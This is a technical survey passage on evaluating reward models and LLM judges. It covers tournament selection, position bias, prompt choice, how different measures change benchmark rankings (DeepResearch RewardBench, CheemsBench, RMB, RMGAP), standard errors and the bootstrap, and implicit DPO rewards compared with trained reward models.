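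*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a knockout bracket, as in a tennis tournament. This method also takes K − 1 comparisons, but those within a round can run at the same time, so eight completions need three rounds instead of seven sequential steps. In the egg example, whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round goes on to win.

The bracket is also more likely to select the best completion. With eight completions, the best one has to win three comparisons in the bracket and between one and seven in the sequential version, depending on its place in the shuffle. If it wins each comparison 90% of the time, independently of the others, it is selected 73% of the time in the bracket and 65% of the time in the sequential version.

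*Reward Reasoning Model* uses a knockout tournament to choose among 32 answers to each test question in mathematics and other subjects, which takes 31 comparisons instead of the 496 in a round robin. Its 32-billion-parameter judge picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time with one verdict per comparison and 79.7% with the majority of five verdicts. The paper uses a round robin and Elo ratings for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every completion.

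### Position effects

A judge's verdict can depend on where a completion appears in the prompt. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judges on pairs of completions in several languages, showing each pair in both orders. On average, the judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons, and they favoured the completion that came first.

The UvA-MT team has the judge compare each pair in both orders. If swapping the order reverses the verdict, the win and the loss cancel and the pair counts as a tie. This doubles the number of calls. Wen and colleagues instead shuffle the positions, which needs no extra calls. Shuffling stops a bias towards the first position from consistently helping one completion, but the bias still affects each verdict.

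Results for whole lists vary widely. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a version of Qwen that can read images chose the best of up to four pictures for each of 300 prompts. It chose the first picture 44.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if position made no difference. The share rose to 51.8% when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with meaningless codes. For the 200 prompts with four pictures, they also tested four orders that put each picture in each position once. The judge chose the same picture all four times on only 27.5% of these prompts.

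Position mattered much less in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where judges ranked five text completions at a time. Over 15,000 rankings, a completion's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, close to the 20% expected without bias. But these are averages, and a judge can favour different positions on different prompts without favouring any overall. Liu and colleagues found that shuffling the reports changed judges' scores by up to seven points.

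In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging over several orders corrects these errors. They took 300 factuality questions from RewardBench 2, showed the judge each list of completions in seven different orders, and had it score every completion from 0 to 100 each time. A completion's final score combined its average score, its average rank, how often it came first and, with a small weight, whether it expressed suitable uncertainty.

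Combining judgments made with the completions in different orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at picking the best completion from 86.0% to 91.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. Repeating the same order gave no reliable gain, so the improvement came from varying the order and not just from asking more often. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.4, which changed 21 wrong answers to right and five right answers to wrong, than for Claude, which changed 17 to right and seven to wrong. The final figures combine three runs of seven orders, which takes 21 calls per question instead of one, although GPT-5.4 got most of its gain from three orders in a single run.

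A common precaution is to tell the judge to ignore the order in which the completions appear. The RewardBench 2 prompt, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces, includes this instruction and requires the judge to choose exactly one of four completions. A judge that finds two completions equally good therefore can't report a tie, and their order may decide which one it picks.

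### Reporting the better of two prompts

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, by having it choose the best completion and by having it rate each one. They published the better result because nobody had yet established the best way to prompt a judge. A reward model has only one way of scoring, so it has only one result.

The choice of prompt can matter a lot. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tried all three methods on 13 judges with at most eight billion parameters each. They used 1,313 questions from four of RewardBench 2's six sets and averaged the results over five runs.

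| Judge | Separate ratings | Pairs | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.2% | 24.8% | 15.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.9% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 17.3% | 19.7% | 21.0% |

Qwen3-8B does much better than Mistral-7B on ratings but much worse when given the whole list. If Wang and colleagues had reported the better of these two results for each judge, the average across the 13 judges would have been 23.8%, almost three percentage points above the average for lists.

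All the averages are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of which method suits a capable judge. Ties may have lowered the averages for ratings, but they can't explain the low averages for lists. Many answers were probably unusable, since each judge had only 512 tokens to reason and give its verdict.

When a judge is tested with two prompts and the higher score is kept, some of the benefit is real, because a developer could also use the prompt that suits the judge best, and the rest is luck. An overall RewardBench 2 score of about 76% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so if the prompts were equally good and their scores independent, the higher score would be about 0.7 points too high on average. The true figure is smaller because both prompts are tested on the same questions, but it could still account for much of the gap at the top of the published table,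 where the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, leads the best reward model by 77.2% to 76.7%.

Some reward models in that table had a similar advantage. Malik and colleagues trained several versions of their own reward models with different settings and random seeds, and listed the best ones. In *LIBRA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned both judges and reward models on a test of whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct. They reported each judge's best result from several prompts, and for each reward model they used the cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" that gave the highest accuracy.

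Choosing each judge's prompt on a separate set of questions would remove luck and still let each judge use the method that suits it. Wang and colleagues publish a score for every prompt, which also lets readers compare judges on the same prompt.

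## Does the choice of measure change which model comes out ahead?

The choice of measure sometimes changes which model comes out ahead, but less often than published tables suggest. When a model leads on pairs but falls behind on full orders, the two measures may be rewarding different things, the test may have used different completions for each measure, or it may have been so small that luck decided the order. Five of the benchmarks introduced so far score the same models in more than one way, which helps to separate these explanations. Newer models have overtaken most of those tested, but the results still show how the measures behave.

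### A leaderboard with five columns

The largest reversals come from DeepResearch RewardBench, where the completions are long research reports. Liu and colleagues took questions from two existing benchmarks and collected reports from 19 families of AI models and research agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini scored the reports against rubrics. Three annotators, all with a PhD or studying for one, then ranked each set independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped the sets the annotators couldn't settle. Reports in a set had to be within 10% of each other in length, so a scorer gained little by preferring long ones.

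This left 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The table gives the results, in percent, for eight of the 19 scorers. "Best" is best-of-N accuracy and "order" is exact match.

| Scorer | Pairs | Best of three | Order of three | Best of four | Order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
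| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 80.6 | 83.3 | 70.3 | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5 | 79.7 | 61.6 | 66.7 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 42.8 | 54.5 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 | 72.7 | 48.5 |

Four models lead or share the lead in at least one column. GPT-4.1 ranks first on pairs but eleventh at picking the best of three, behind ArmoRM, a reward model with only eight billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first at picking the best of three but gets the full order of four right only about half as often as Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

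The overall winner depends on how the columns are weighted. Liu and colleagues weight each column by its number of sets, so pairs make up almost half of the total. Gemini then comes first with 78.9%, ahead of the Qwen models with 77.8% each. If all five columns counted equally, Qwen3-235B-Instruct would lead with 74.4%, Gemini would drop to third with 71.2%, and GPT-4.1, with 58.0%, would fall below the Llama reward model.

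### Different reports or a different measure?

The pairs and the sets of three are different test items, so GPT-4.1's results don't establish that it is good at comparing pairs and bad at finding the best of several. The two published scores for the sets of three also show that the choice of measure can't fully explain the difference in its results.

Gemini would still beat GPT-4.1 on the sets of three if the test counted correct pairs. GPT-4.1 put 47.1% of these sets in exactly the right order, so all three pairs were correct. In another 13.0%, it picked the best report but swapped the other two, so two pairs were correct. In the remaining 39.9%, it picked the wrong report as best, which leaves at most two correct pairs and possibly none. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore between 56% and 82%, and the same calculation for Gemini gives 84% to 90%. These ranges assume that both published scores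 come from the same rankings.

GPT-4.1's lead must depend on something else that differs between the pairs and the sets of three. GPT-4.1 may be better at judging the particular reports used in the pairs. It may also judge less accurately when a prompt contains three long reports, since the judges saw all the reports in a set together. To find out, researchers could split each set of three into pairs and show GPT-4.1 two reports at a time.

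The labels may also affect which model comes out ahead. GPT-4.1 helped score some of the reports early on, but this would explain its results only if those reports were mostly in the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have an advantage throughout, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family, scored many of the reports.

Scores on Long-RewardBench can depend heavily on the form of the task. Tang and colleagues asked judges to choose between two completions and, in a separate part of the test, to rank two, three or four. Choosing between two completions and ranking two require the same decision, but Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B scored 49% to 60% across the choosing tasks and 0% at ranking two. Tang and colleagues attribute scores below chance mainly to wrongly formatted answers, and this judge had been trained to choose between two completions.

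In DeepResearch RewardBench's sets of four reports, the choice of measure does reverse the order of two judges. Gemini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct each picked the best report in 26 sets. Gemini's percentages fit 32 sets instead of 33, so one of its answers is probably missing. Qwen also ordered the other three reports correctly in 20 of its 26 sets, while Gemini did so in 10. There is therefore no reason to prefer either judge for picking the best report, but Qwen is the better choice for a full ranking.

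### Comparing whole leaderboards

In a large table of scores, it is easy to find two models that swap places when the measure changes. Spearman's correlation shows how much the whole leaderboard changes, because it can compare two orders of models just as it compares two orders of completions. It is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the correlations, calculated from the published scores.

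| Benchmark | Columns compared | Test items | Scorers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMGAP | Pairs and best of four | Same | 24 | 0.997 |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | Best and order of three | Same | 19 | 0.98 |
| CheemsBench, public prompts | Pairs and exact match | Same | 36 | 0.95 |
| CheemsBench, users' prompts | Pairs and exact match | Same | 36 | 0.94 |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | Best and order of four | Same | 19 | 0.84 |
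| RMB, helpfulness | Pairs and best-of-N | Overlapping | 19 | 0.93 |
| RMB, harmlessness | Pairs and best-of-N | Overlapping | 19 | 0.65 |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | Pairs and best of three | Different | 19 | 0.81 |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | Order of three and order of four | Different | 19 | 0.79 |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | Pairs and order of four | Different | 19 | 0.75 |

When both measures use the same items, the model rankings are nearly identical in all but one case, which has only 33 sets. The correlation between the rankings on sets of three and sets of four is lower, at 0.79, although both use exact match. Changing the reports and the number in each set altered the rankings more than switching from best-of-N accuracy to exact match on the same reports.

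A high correlation can hide disagreement among the best models, because the weak ones come last on any measure. Among the seven large general-purpose judges in DeepResearch RewardBench, the correlation between scores on pairs and scores on best of three is exactly zero. Removing GPT-4.1 would make it clearly positive.

### RMGAP and CheemsBench

On RMGAP, models rank in nearly the same order whether they are scored on pairs of completions or on picking the best of four. Only four pairs of adjacent models swap places. Each prompt asks for a particular style, such as a formal definition or a casual explanation, and one of the four completions fits it. The two measures agree so closely partly because both use the same three comparisons, between the right completion and each wrong one. Zhou and Li report that the highest pairwise accuracy is 70.0% and the highest best-of-four accuracy is 49.3%,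 and conclude that doing well on pairs doesn't necessarily carry over to picking the best. However, most of the drop in scores occurs because a random guess is less likely to be right among four completions than between two.

One of these swaps changes which model comes first. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B leads Qwen3-235B on pairs, 70.0% to 69.8%, but trails it on best of four, 49.2% to 49.3%. Both gaps are too small to show that either model is better.

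RMGAP's other measure, consistency across paraphrases of a prompt, does change which ranking method comes out ahead. When Qwen3-235B ranked all four completions together, it got 69.8% of pairs right but repeated its ranking only 16.3% of the time. When it rated them separately, its accuracy fell to 58.1% but its consistency rose to 40.0%. Zhou and Li shuffled the list before each ranking, though, so some of the inconsistency may come from the order of the completions rather than the wording of the prompt.

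CheemsBench gives a clearer example of two measures ranking models differently on the same judgments. On its public prompts, the reward model GRM-Llama3-8B gets 72.8% of pairs right and ArmoRM gets 71.5%, but ArmoRM leads on exact match, 30.8% to 28.1%. ArmoRM ranks 19th on pairs and ninth on exact match. On the users' prompts, it ranks 18th on pairs and sixth on exact match. Since ArmoRM ranks higher on exact match in two separate sets of prompts, this is unlikely to be luck. Its mistakes are probably concentrated on fewer prompts, which leaves more prompts with no mistakes.

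On the users' prompts, the judge Doubao-pro-128k and the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3 get nearly the same share of pairs right (66.2% and 66.7%), but FsfairX gets the full order exactly right more often (22.4% against 16.4%). Doubao's pairwise verdicts may contain cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle rules out an exact match, and a reward model's scores can't produce one.

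The leading models on CheemsBench are close on both measures. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model of their own that beats all the others on both, at 85.7% and 50.8% on the public prompts. Among the next ten by pairwise accuracy, the correlation between the measures falls to 0.70. (This leaves out GPT-4o, whose scores differ between two of the paper's tables.)

### RMB

RMB (2024) draws its pairs and lists from the same pool of prompts and completions, but they aren't the same items. Zhou and colleagues left out pairs with a large difference in quality and describe no such limit for the lists.

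On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro and ArmoRM have almost the same pairwise accuracy (66.1% and 66.3%), but their best-of-N accuracy is 29.9% and 49.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place on pairwise accuracy (76.4%) to 12th on best-of-N accuracy (51.8%).

The way judges compare completions may explain part of this. Gemini has to pick the winner over each loser in a separate comparison. If each verdict is right 66.1% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right 29% of the time on a list with three losers. A reward model uses the same score for the winner in every comparison, so a winner that beats one loser is likely to beat the others too. Zhou and colleagues also found that some judges gave neutral answers about harmful content because of their safety rules, and a single neutral answer is enough to fail a whole list. But this doesn't affect every judge, since GPT-4o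 comes first on both harmlessness measures.

The correlation of 0.65 for harmlessness probably makes the measures look more different than they are. Skywork's 70-billion-parameter critic scores 61.4% on both pairs and lists, and its 8-billion-parameter critic scores 57.8% on both. A judge could get the same score on both only if its mistakes followed a very unusual pattern. It is hard to believe this happened twice, to three decimal places, so one column was probably copied into the other. Without these two judges, the correlation is 0.91, close to the 0.93 for helpfulness. The paper's remark that critic models do relatively well on best-of-N tests may rest partly on the same error.

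### How much of a score is luck?

A test uses only a sample of the prompts it could have used. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if researchers drew another sample of the same size. For best-of-N accuracy and exact match, where each prompt is either right or wrong, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

with $p$ the score and $M$ the number of prompts. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 60.6% of the 33 sets of four exactly right, so its standard error is √(0.606 × 0.394 / 33), or 8.5 percentage points. A score is usually within two standard errors of the value that a very large test would give, which here means anywhere from about 44% to 77%.

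| Result | Score | Sets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, pairs | 91.9% | 160 | 2.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best of three | 91.3% | 138 | 2.4 points |
| GPT-4.1, best of three | 60.1% | 138 | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, order of four | 60.6% | 33 | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, order of four | 31.3% | 32 | 8.2 points |

GPT-4.1's 32-point drop from pairs to best of three is far too large to be luck. The second and third places on the order of four are less certain, because models nine points apart on that measure could easily swap places on a new sample. The standard errors also leave out other sources of variation, such as the order of the reports in the prompt.

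The top score in a column is also likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose 19 equally good models would each get 30% on a very large test. If each were tested on only 33 sets and their luck were independent, the best score would average about 45%. On a real test, all the models are tested on the same sets, so their luck is partly shared, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

### Resampling whole prompts

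The formula above doesn't work for pairwise accuracy when a prompt supplies several pairs, because those pairs are not independent.

A test of 500 prompts with four completions each gives 3,000 pairs. A scorer that ranks half of the prompts perfectly and ranks the rest at random gets 75% of pairs right. If researchers treat the pairs as independent, they get a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The correct figure is 1.4 points, because the number of correct pairs varies so much from prompt to prompt.

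Researchers can get the right figure without a special formula by using the bootstrap. They draw 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keep all six pairs from each prompt drawn. They calculate the score, repeat the process a few thousand times, and measure how much the scores vary. If they drew single pairs instead, they would break up the groups of related mistakes and understate the uncertainty, as they would with the formula that treats pairs as independent.

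The correction can be large enough to matter for published rankings. CheemsBench has 7,838 pairs from 1,146 public prompts. For a scorer with 75% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points if all pairs are independent and could reach about 1.3 points if the scorer got each prompt's pairs either all right or all wrong. On these pairs, the judge Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scores 75.5% and the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.4%, a gap much smaller than either standard error.

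Prompts can be related too. RMGAP's 13,164 prompts come from only 1,097 original questions, and the 12 prompts from each question share the same four completions, so researchers should resample the questions rather than the prompts. In DeepResearch RewardBench, Liu and colleagues considered every possible combination of the reports on a question and then filtered the combinations, so one question may have supplied several sets. If so, the standard errors in the table above are too small.

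### Comparing two scorers on the same prompts

Two scorers tested on different prompts can get different scores because one set was easier. Giving both scorers the same prompts removes this source of error, but researchers also have to compare the scorers prompt by prompt, which they can't do from the two totals alone.

Suppose two scorers rank completions for the same 1,000 prompts, and the first gets 40% exactly right and the second 35%.

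| | Second scorer right | Second scorer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First scorer right** | 300 | 100 |
| **First scorer wrong** | 50 | 550 |

The 850 prompts on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to decide which is better. The difference comes entirely from the other 150, of which the first scorer wins 100 and the second 50. If $b$ and $c$ are these two numbers, the difference between the scores is $(b-c)/M$ and its standard error is

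$$\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{M}}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.2 points. If each scorer had ranked completions for a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 2.2 points. The five-point lead is therefore about four standard errors with the pairing and a little over two without it. For pairwise accuracy, researchers can use the bootstrap, drawing the same prompts for both scorers each time and recording the difference.

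The published totals for DeepResearch RewardBench give a range for how many pairs two judges disagreed on, though not the exact number. GPT-4.1 got 147 of the 160 pairs right and Gemini got 131. They disagreed on 16 pairs if Gemini also missed all 13 that GPT-4.1 missed, and on 42 if they never missed the same pair. The standard error of GPT-4.1's 10-point lead is therefore between 2.4 and 4.0 points, and the lead is convincing either way.

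Qwen3-235B-Instruct ordered all four completions correctly in about 10 more sets than Gemini did, a lead of roughly 30 points. The standard error of this lead could be anywhere from 8 to 16 points, depending on how many sets both models got right. Only the results for each set would show that number. The evidence that Qwen is better at this task is strong if the standard error is 8 points, but if it is 16, the lead is slightly less than two standard errors.

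### How many prompts a five-point difference needs

A test should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two scorers on the same prompts, the number of prompts needed is roughly

$$M \approx 7.85 \times \frac{D - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

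where $\delta$ is the difference between their scores and $D$ is the share of prompts on which exactly one of them is right. The table applies this to a five-point difference in exact match.

| Prompts on which exactly one scorer is right | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 460 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 47% | 1,470 |

The last row describes two scorers with 40% and 35% exact match whose mistakes are unrelated. Two versions of the same reward model would probably disagree much less often, so a few hundred prompts may be enough to compare them.

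The formula also gives the smallest difference an existing test can detect. With 33 sets and two models that disagree on 30% of them, that difference is about 24 points. With 1,146 prompts and disagreement on 20%, it is about 3.7 points. The six best outside models on CheemsBench's public prompts all score between 31.7% and 32.9% on exact match, so their order means little.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the measure. Zhou and colleagues argue that best-of-N accuracy distinguishes models better than pairwise accuracy because its scores are more spread out. But best-of-N is either right or wrong on each prompt, so it also varies more from prompt to prompt than pairwise accuracy, which averages over several pairs. The Mallows model can show which effect is larger. The next table compares two scorers with noise levels of 0.3 and 0.45, each ranking four completions per prompt, assuming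 their mistakes are unrelated.

| Measure | Better scorer | Worse scorer | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 84% | 75% | 80 |
| Exact match | 39% | 24% | 145 |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 71% | 57% | 205 |

Pairwise accuracy has the smallest gap and still needs the fewest prompts, because each prompt contributes six comparisons. Best-of-N accuracy needs about two and a half times as many. These results hold when one scorer is better throughout the ranking. If two scorers differ only in how well they identify the best completion, best-of-N accuracy may need fewer prompts, because pairwise accuracy also counts pairs on which the scorers are equally good, which shrinks the difference between them.

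## How can a reference model and its fine-tuned version be scored as rankers?

A reference model and its fine-tuned version are both ordinary language models, so neither outputs a score for a completion. Researchers have to calculate one from the token probabilities, which they can do in three ways. The choice can make the same fine-tuned model appear to rank every pair of completions correctly or every pair wrongly.

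### Likelihood, length-normalised likelihood and implicit reward

The first is the total log-likelihood $\ell(y)$, the sum of a completion's token log-probabilities. For a completion with $T$ tokens, the length-normalised likelihood and the implicit reward are

$$\bar\ell(y) = \frac{\ell(y)}{T}, \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Users get text from the fine-tuned model, which draws each token from its predicted probabilities, so a completion with a higher total likelihood is more likely to come out word for word. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider ranking by likelihood more important in practice than ranking by implicit reward, which depends on the ratio between the fine-tuned and reference models' likelihoods.

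Length-normalised likelihood is useful for comparing texts of different lengths, but no known method generates text from it. Researchers can also weight the tokens unequally. Zhou and Li test a score in which each token's log-probability counts 7% less than the one before. Completions in their benchmark average several hundred tokens or more, but the first 50 tokens carry 97% of the weight.

Researchers can rank completions by the implicit reward that DPO trains without knowing β, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the order. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also writes out a term that depends only on the prompt. Researchers can ignore this term because it is the same for every completion of that prompt.

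The implicit reward can't rank completions for the reference model. Putting the reference model in place of the fine-tuned one gives $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is zero for every completion, so all the completions tie. The reference model's accuracy then depends only on the rule for ties. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a correct pair, so the reference model scores 50%. The DPO code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a pair as correct only if the better completion has a strictly higher implicit reward, so the reference model scores 0%.

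A training log from such code could therefore show accuracy jumping from 0% to over 50% in the first few steps just because ties have broken. To find out whether training improved a model's ranking, researchers have to compare the model's total or length-normalised likelihoods before and after training.

### One model, three verdicts

This example uses four completions that are longer than the egg answers, and their gold order is A, B, C, D. The table gives invented log-probabilities for them before and after preference training.

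| Completion | Tokens | Reference, total | Fine-tuned, total | Reference, per token | Fine-tuned, per token | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −120 | −115 | −1.20 | −1.15 | +5 |
| B | 84 | −100 | −98 | −1.19 | −1.17 | +2 |
| C | 70 | −90 | −91 | −1.29 | −1.30 | −1 |
| D | 60 | −80 | −84 | −1.33 | −1.40 | −4 |

Sorting by each score gives these orders:

| Score | Reference model | Fine-tuned model |
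|---|---|---|
| Total likelihood | D, C, B, A (0 of 6 pairs) | D, C, B, A (0 of 6 pairs) |
| Length-normalised likelihood | B, A, C, D (5 of 6 pairs) | A, B, C, D (6 of 6 pairs) |
| Implicit reward | No order | A, B, C, D (6 of 6 pairs) |

The fine-tuned model still ranks the completions in the reverse of the preferred order when scored by total likelihood. Its pairwise accuracy is 0%, it picks the worst completion as the best, and it fails exact match. The same model is perfect on all three measures when scored by implicit reward. With length-normalised likelihood, the ranking is already good before fine-tuning and improves slightly after it.

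Training moved the likelihoods in the right direction, shrinking D's lead over A from 40 to 31. None of the measures can reflect this, because they use only the order of the completions. As in the egg example, the DPO loss has fallen (from 0.69 to 0.34 for this pair, with β at 0.1) although the worse completion is still more probable. A developer who looked only at the implicit-reward accuracy in the training log would see 100%.

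The likelihood order of four particular texts is weak evidence about the quality of the others that the fine-tuned model could write, so it doesn't show that the model will write answers like D. The model will almost certainly never write D word for word, because D has a probability of only about 3 in 10³⁷.

### RewardBench with and without the reference model

The first version of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested implicit rewards by scoring chat models trained with DPO alongside trained reward models. A DPO model got a pair right if the better completion had the higher ratio of fine-tuned to reference probability.

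DPO models took 15 of the top 20 places in the first published results of *RewardBench* (2024). One of them, Tülu 2 70B, came second with 77.0%, behind the trained reward model Starling-RM-34B with 81.5%. DPO models did much worse on older preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and SHP, where Tülu averaged 52.8% and Starling 71.4%. In a later version of the paper, the reward model ArmoRM led with 89.0%, and Tülu was well behind at 76.1%.

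Some developers didn't say whether their reference model was the pretrained model or a later version that had been through supervised fine-tuning. When Lambert and colleagues scored with a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about chance. With the wrong reference model, the ratio mixes the effect of preference training with every other difference between the two models.

A researcher without the right reference model can rank completions by the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone. The later version of the paper reports how much lower 14 DPO models scored this way. The table shows its results in percentage points, averaged over the models.

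| Section of the benchmark | Change without the reference model |
|---|---|
| Chat (mostly easy comparisons) | −0.3 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions and close comparisons) | −20.8 |
| Safety (when to refuse a request) | −28.3 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | +3.2 |
| Overall | −11.6 |

Every model lost 4.5 to 18.0 points of accuracy overall. The reasoning scores probably held up because many of the code pairs differ in only one or two tokens. The completions in these pairs have nearly the same length and text, so subtracting the reference model's likelihood removes little that could distort the comparison.

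The average for Chat combines two opposite results. Without a reference model, eleven models lost about 9 points each, but three Qwen1.5 chat models gained between 25 and 36, rising from 54% to 62%, not far above chance, to 87% to 89%. Qwen's developers had not documented the reference model, so RewardBench may have used the wrong one. That can't fully explain the low Chat scores, though, because the same three models scored well on reasoning with the same reference model.

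Leaving out the reference model also changed how the models ranked against each other. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat rose from 11th of the 14 to first, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets of overall scores was only 0.31. A published accuracy for a DPO model therefore means little unless the researchers say which score they used and, for the implicit reward, which reference model.

### Implicit rewards against trained reward models

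The RewardBench results can't show whether implicit rewards are inherently worse, because the models differed in size, data and training. Razin and colleagues removed these differences by training each of six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, in two ways on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. One version got an added layer that outputs a score, and the other used the implicit reward. The table gives average accuracies.

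| Training data | Test data | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
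| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The trained reward models did better than the implicit rewards on new chat answers, and they kept their lead when GPT-4.1 reworded the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The gap was largest in mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions, the implicit rewards were almost perfect on new pairs from that set but close to guessing on mathematics from RewardBench. The implicit rewards did better only when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. The chat test has only 200 pairs, but the gap there was consistent across language models.

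Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each kind of scorer learns from an example. A trained reward model scores a text from an internal summary of the whole text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar summaries, so learning that one answer is good also raises the scores of its paraphrases. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens in the text. At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so raising the probability of "yes" can lower that of "certainly", even though the two mean the same.

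In a small experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of scorer to prefer answers that agreed with a given statement over answers that disagreed. Both then ranked every pair correctly in the original wordings, such as "A truthful reply is yes". On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the trained reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit rewards towards the wrong answers.

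Razin and colleagues found that a language model's implicit reward can recognise correct answers even when the model fails to write any. This is evidence against another explanation for weak implicit rewards, that the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Each prompt described a network of ten points, and a correct answer was a route that visited every point once and returned to the start. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the trained reward model, although the same language model didn't write a single correct route.

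A model can rank answers perfectly by implicit reward and still almost never produce the ones it ranks first, because the implicit reward measures only how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. With β at 0.1, correct answers lead incorrect ones by 0.5 if fine-tuning makes each correct answer e⁵, or about 148, times as probable and leaves the probabilities of incorrect ones unchanged. If the correct answers' combined probability was one in a billion billion before fine-tuning, the model will still almost never write one.

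Razin and colleagues also tried implicit reward models with no reference model, and the gap remained. This doesn't contradict the RewardBench results, which came from models that were trained with a reference model but scored without it.

Zhou and Li (2026) found similar results when they compared two eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, a reward model and a DPO model, on prompts that each call for a particular style.

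| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 DPO model, implicit reward | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, discounted likelihood | 61.3% | 37.2% |

The last row uses the score that gives early tokens more weight. It needs no reference model and did better than the implicit reward, although the two rows come from different language models. The benchmark's design may help likelihood scores. Each of the four completions is the right answer to some prompts and a wrong answer to others, so a scorer that always picked the shorter completion would get exactly 50% of pairs right. On an ordinary dataset where the better answers are longer, that scorer would get less than 50% right.

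*RM-Bench* (2024), which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to stylistic bias, found that DPO models did better than comparable trained reward models. This finding and the UltraFeedback models' results on mathematics and code suggest that the better choice depends on the test data. Razin and colleagues' evidence for trained reward models is strongest on tests that reword familiar material.

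### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A before-and-after comparison should measure only the effect of training, so both models have to score exactly the same completions. Any that are too long should be left out for both models, since truncating them is riskier. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a mismatch when models learn from labels on whole answers but then have to score unfinished ones. Razin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing every example with a prompt or completion over 512 tokens.

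The prompt template also has to match. Chat models are trained with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Supervised fine-tuning usually includes these markers, but pretraining may not. If researchers use a pretrained model as the reference, some of the measured change may come from learning the format.

The models need the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose both models assign a completion a log-probability of −100, but one tokeniser divides it into 80 tokens and the other into 100. The length-normalised scores are then −1.25 and −1.00, even though the probabilities are equal.

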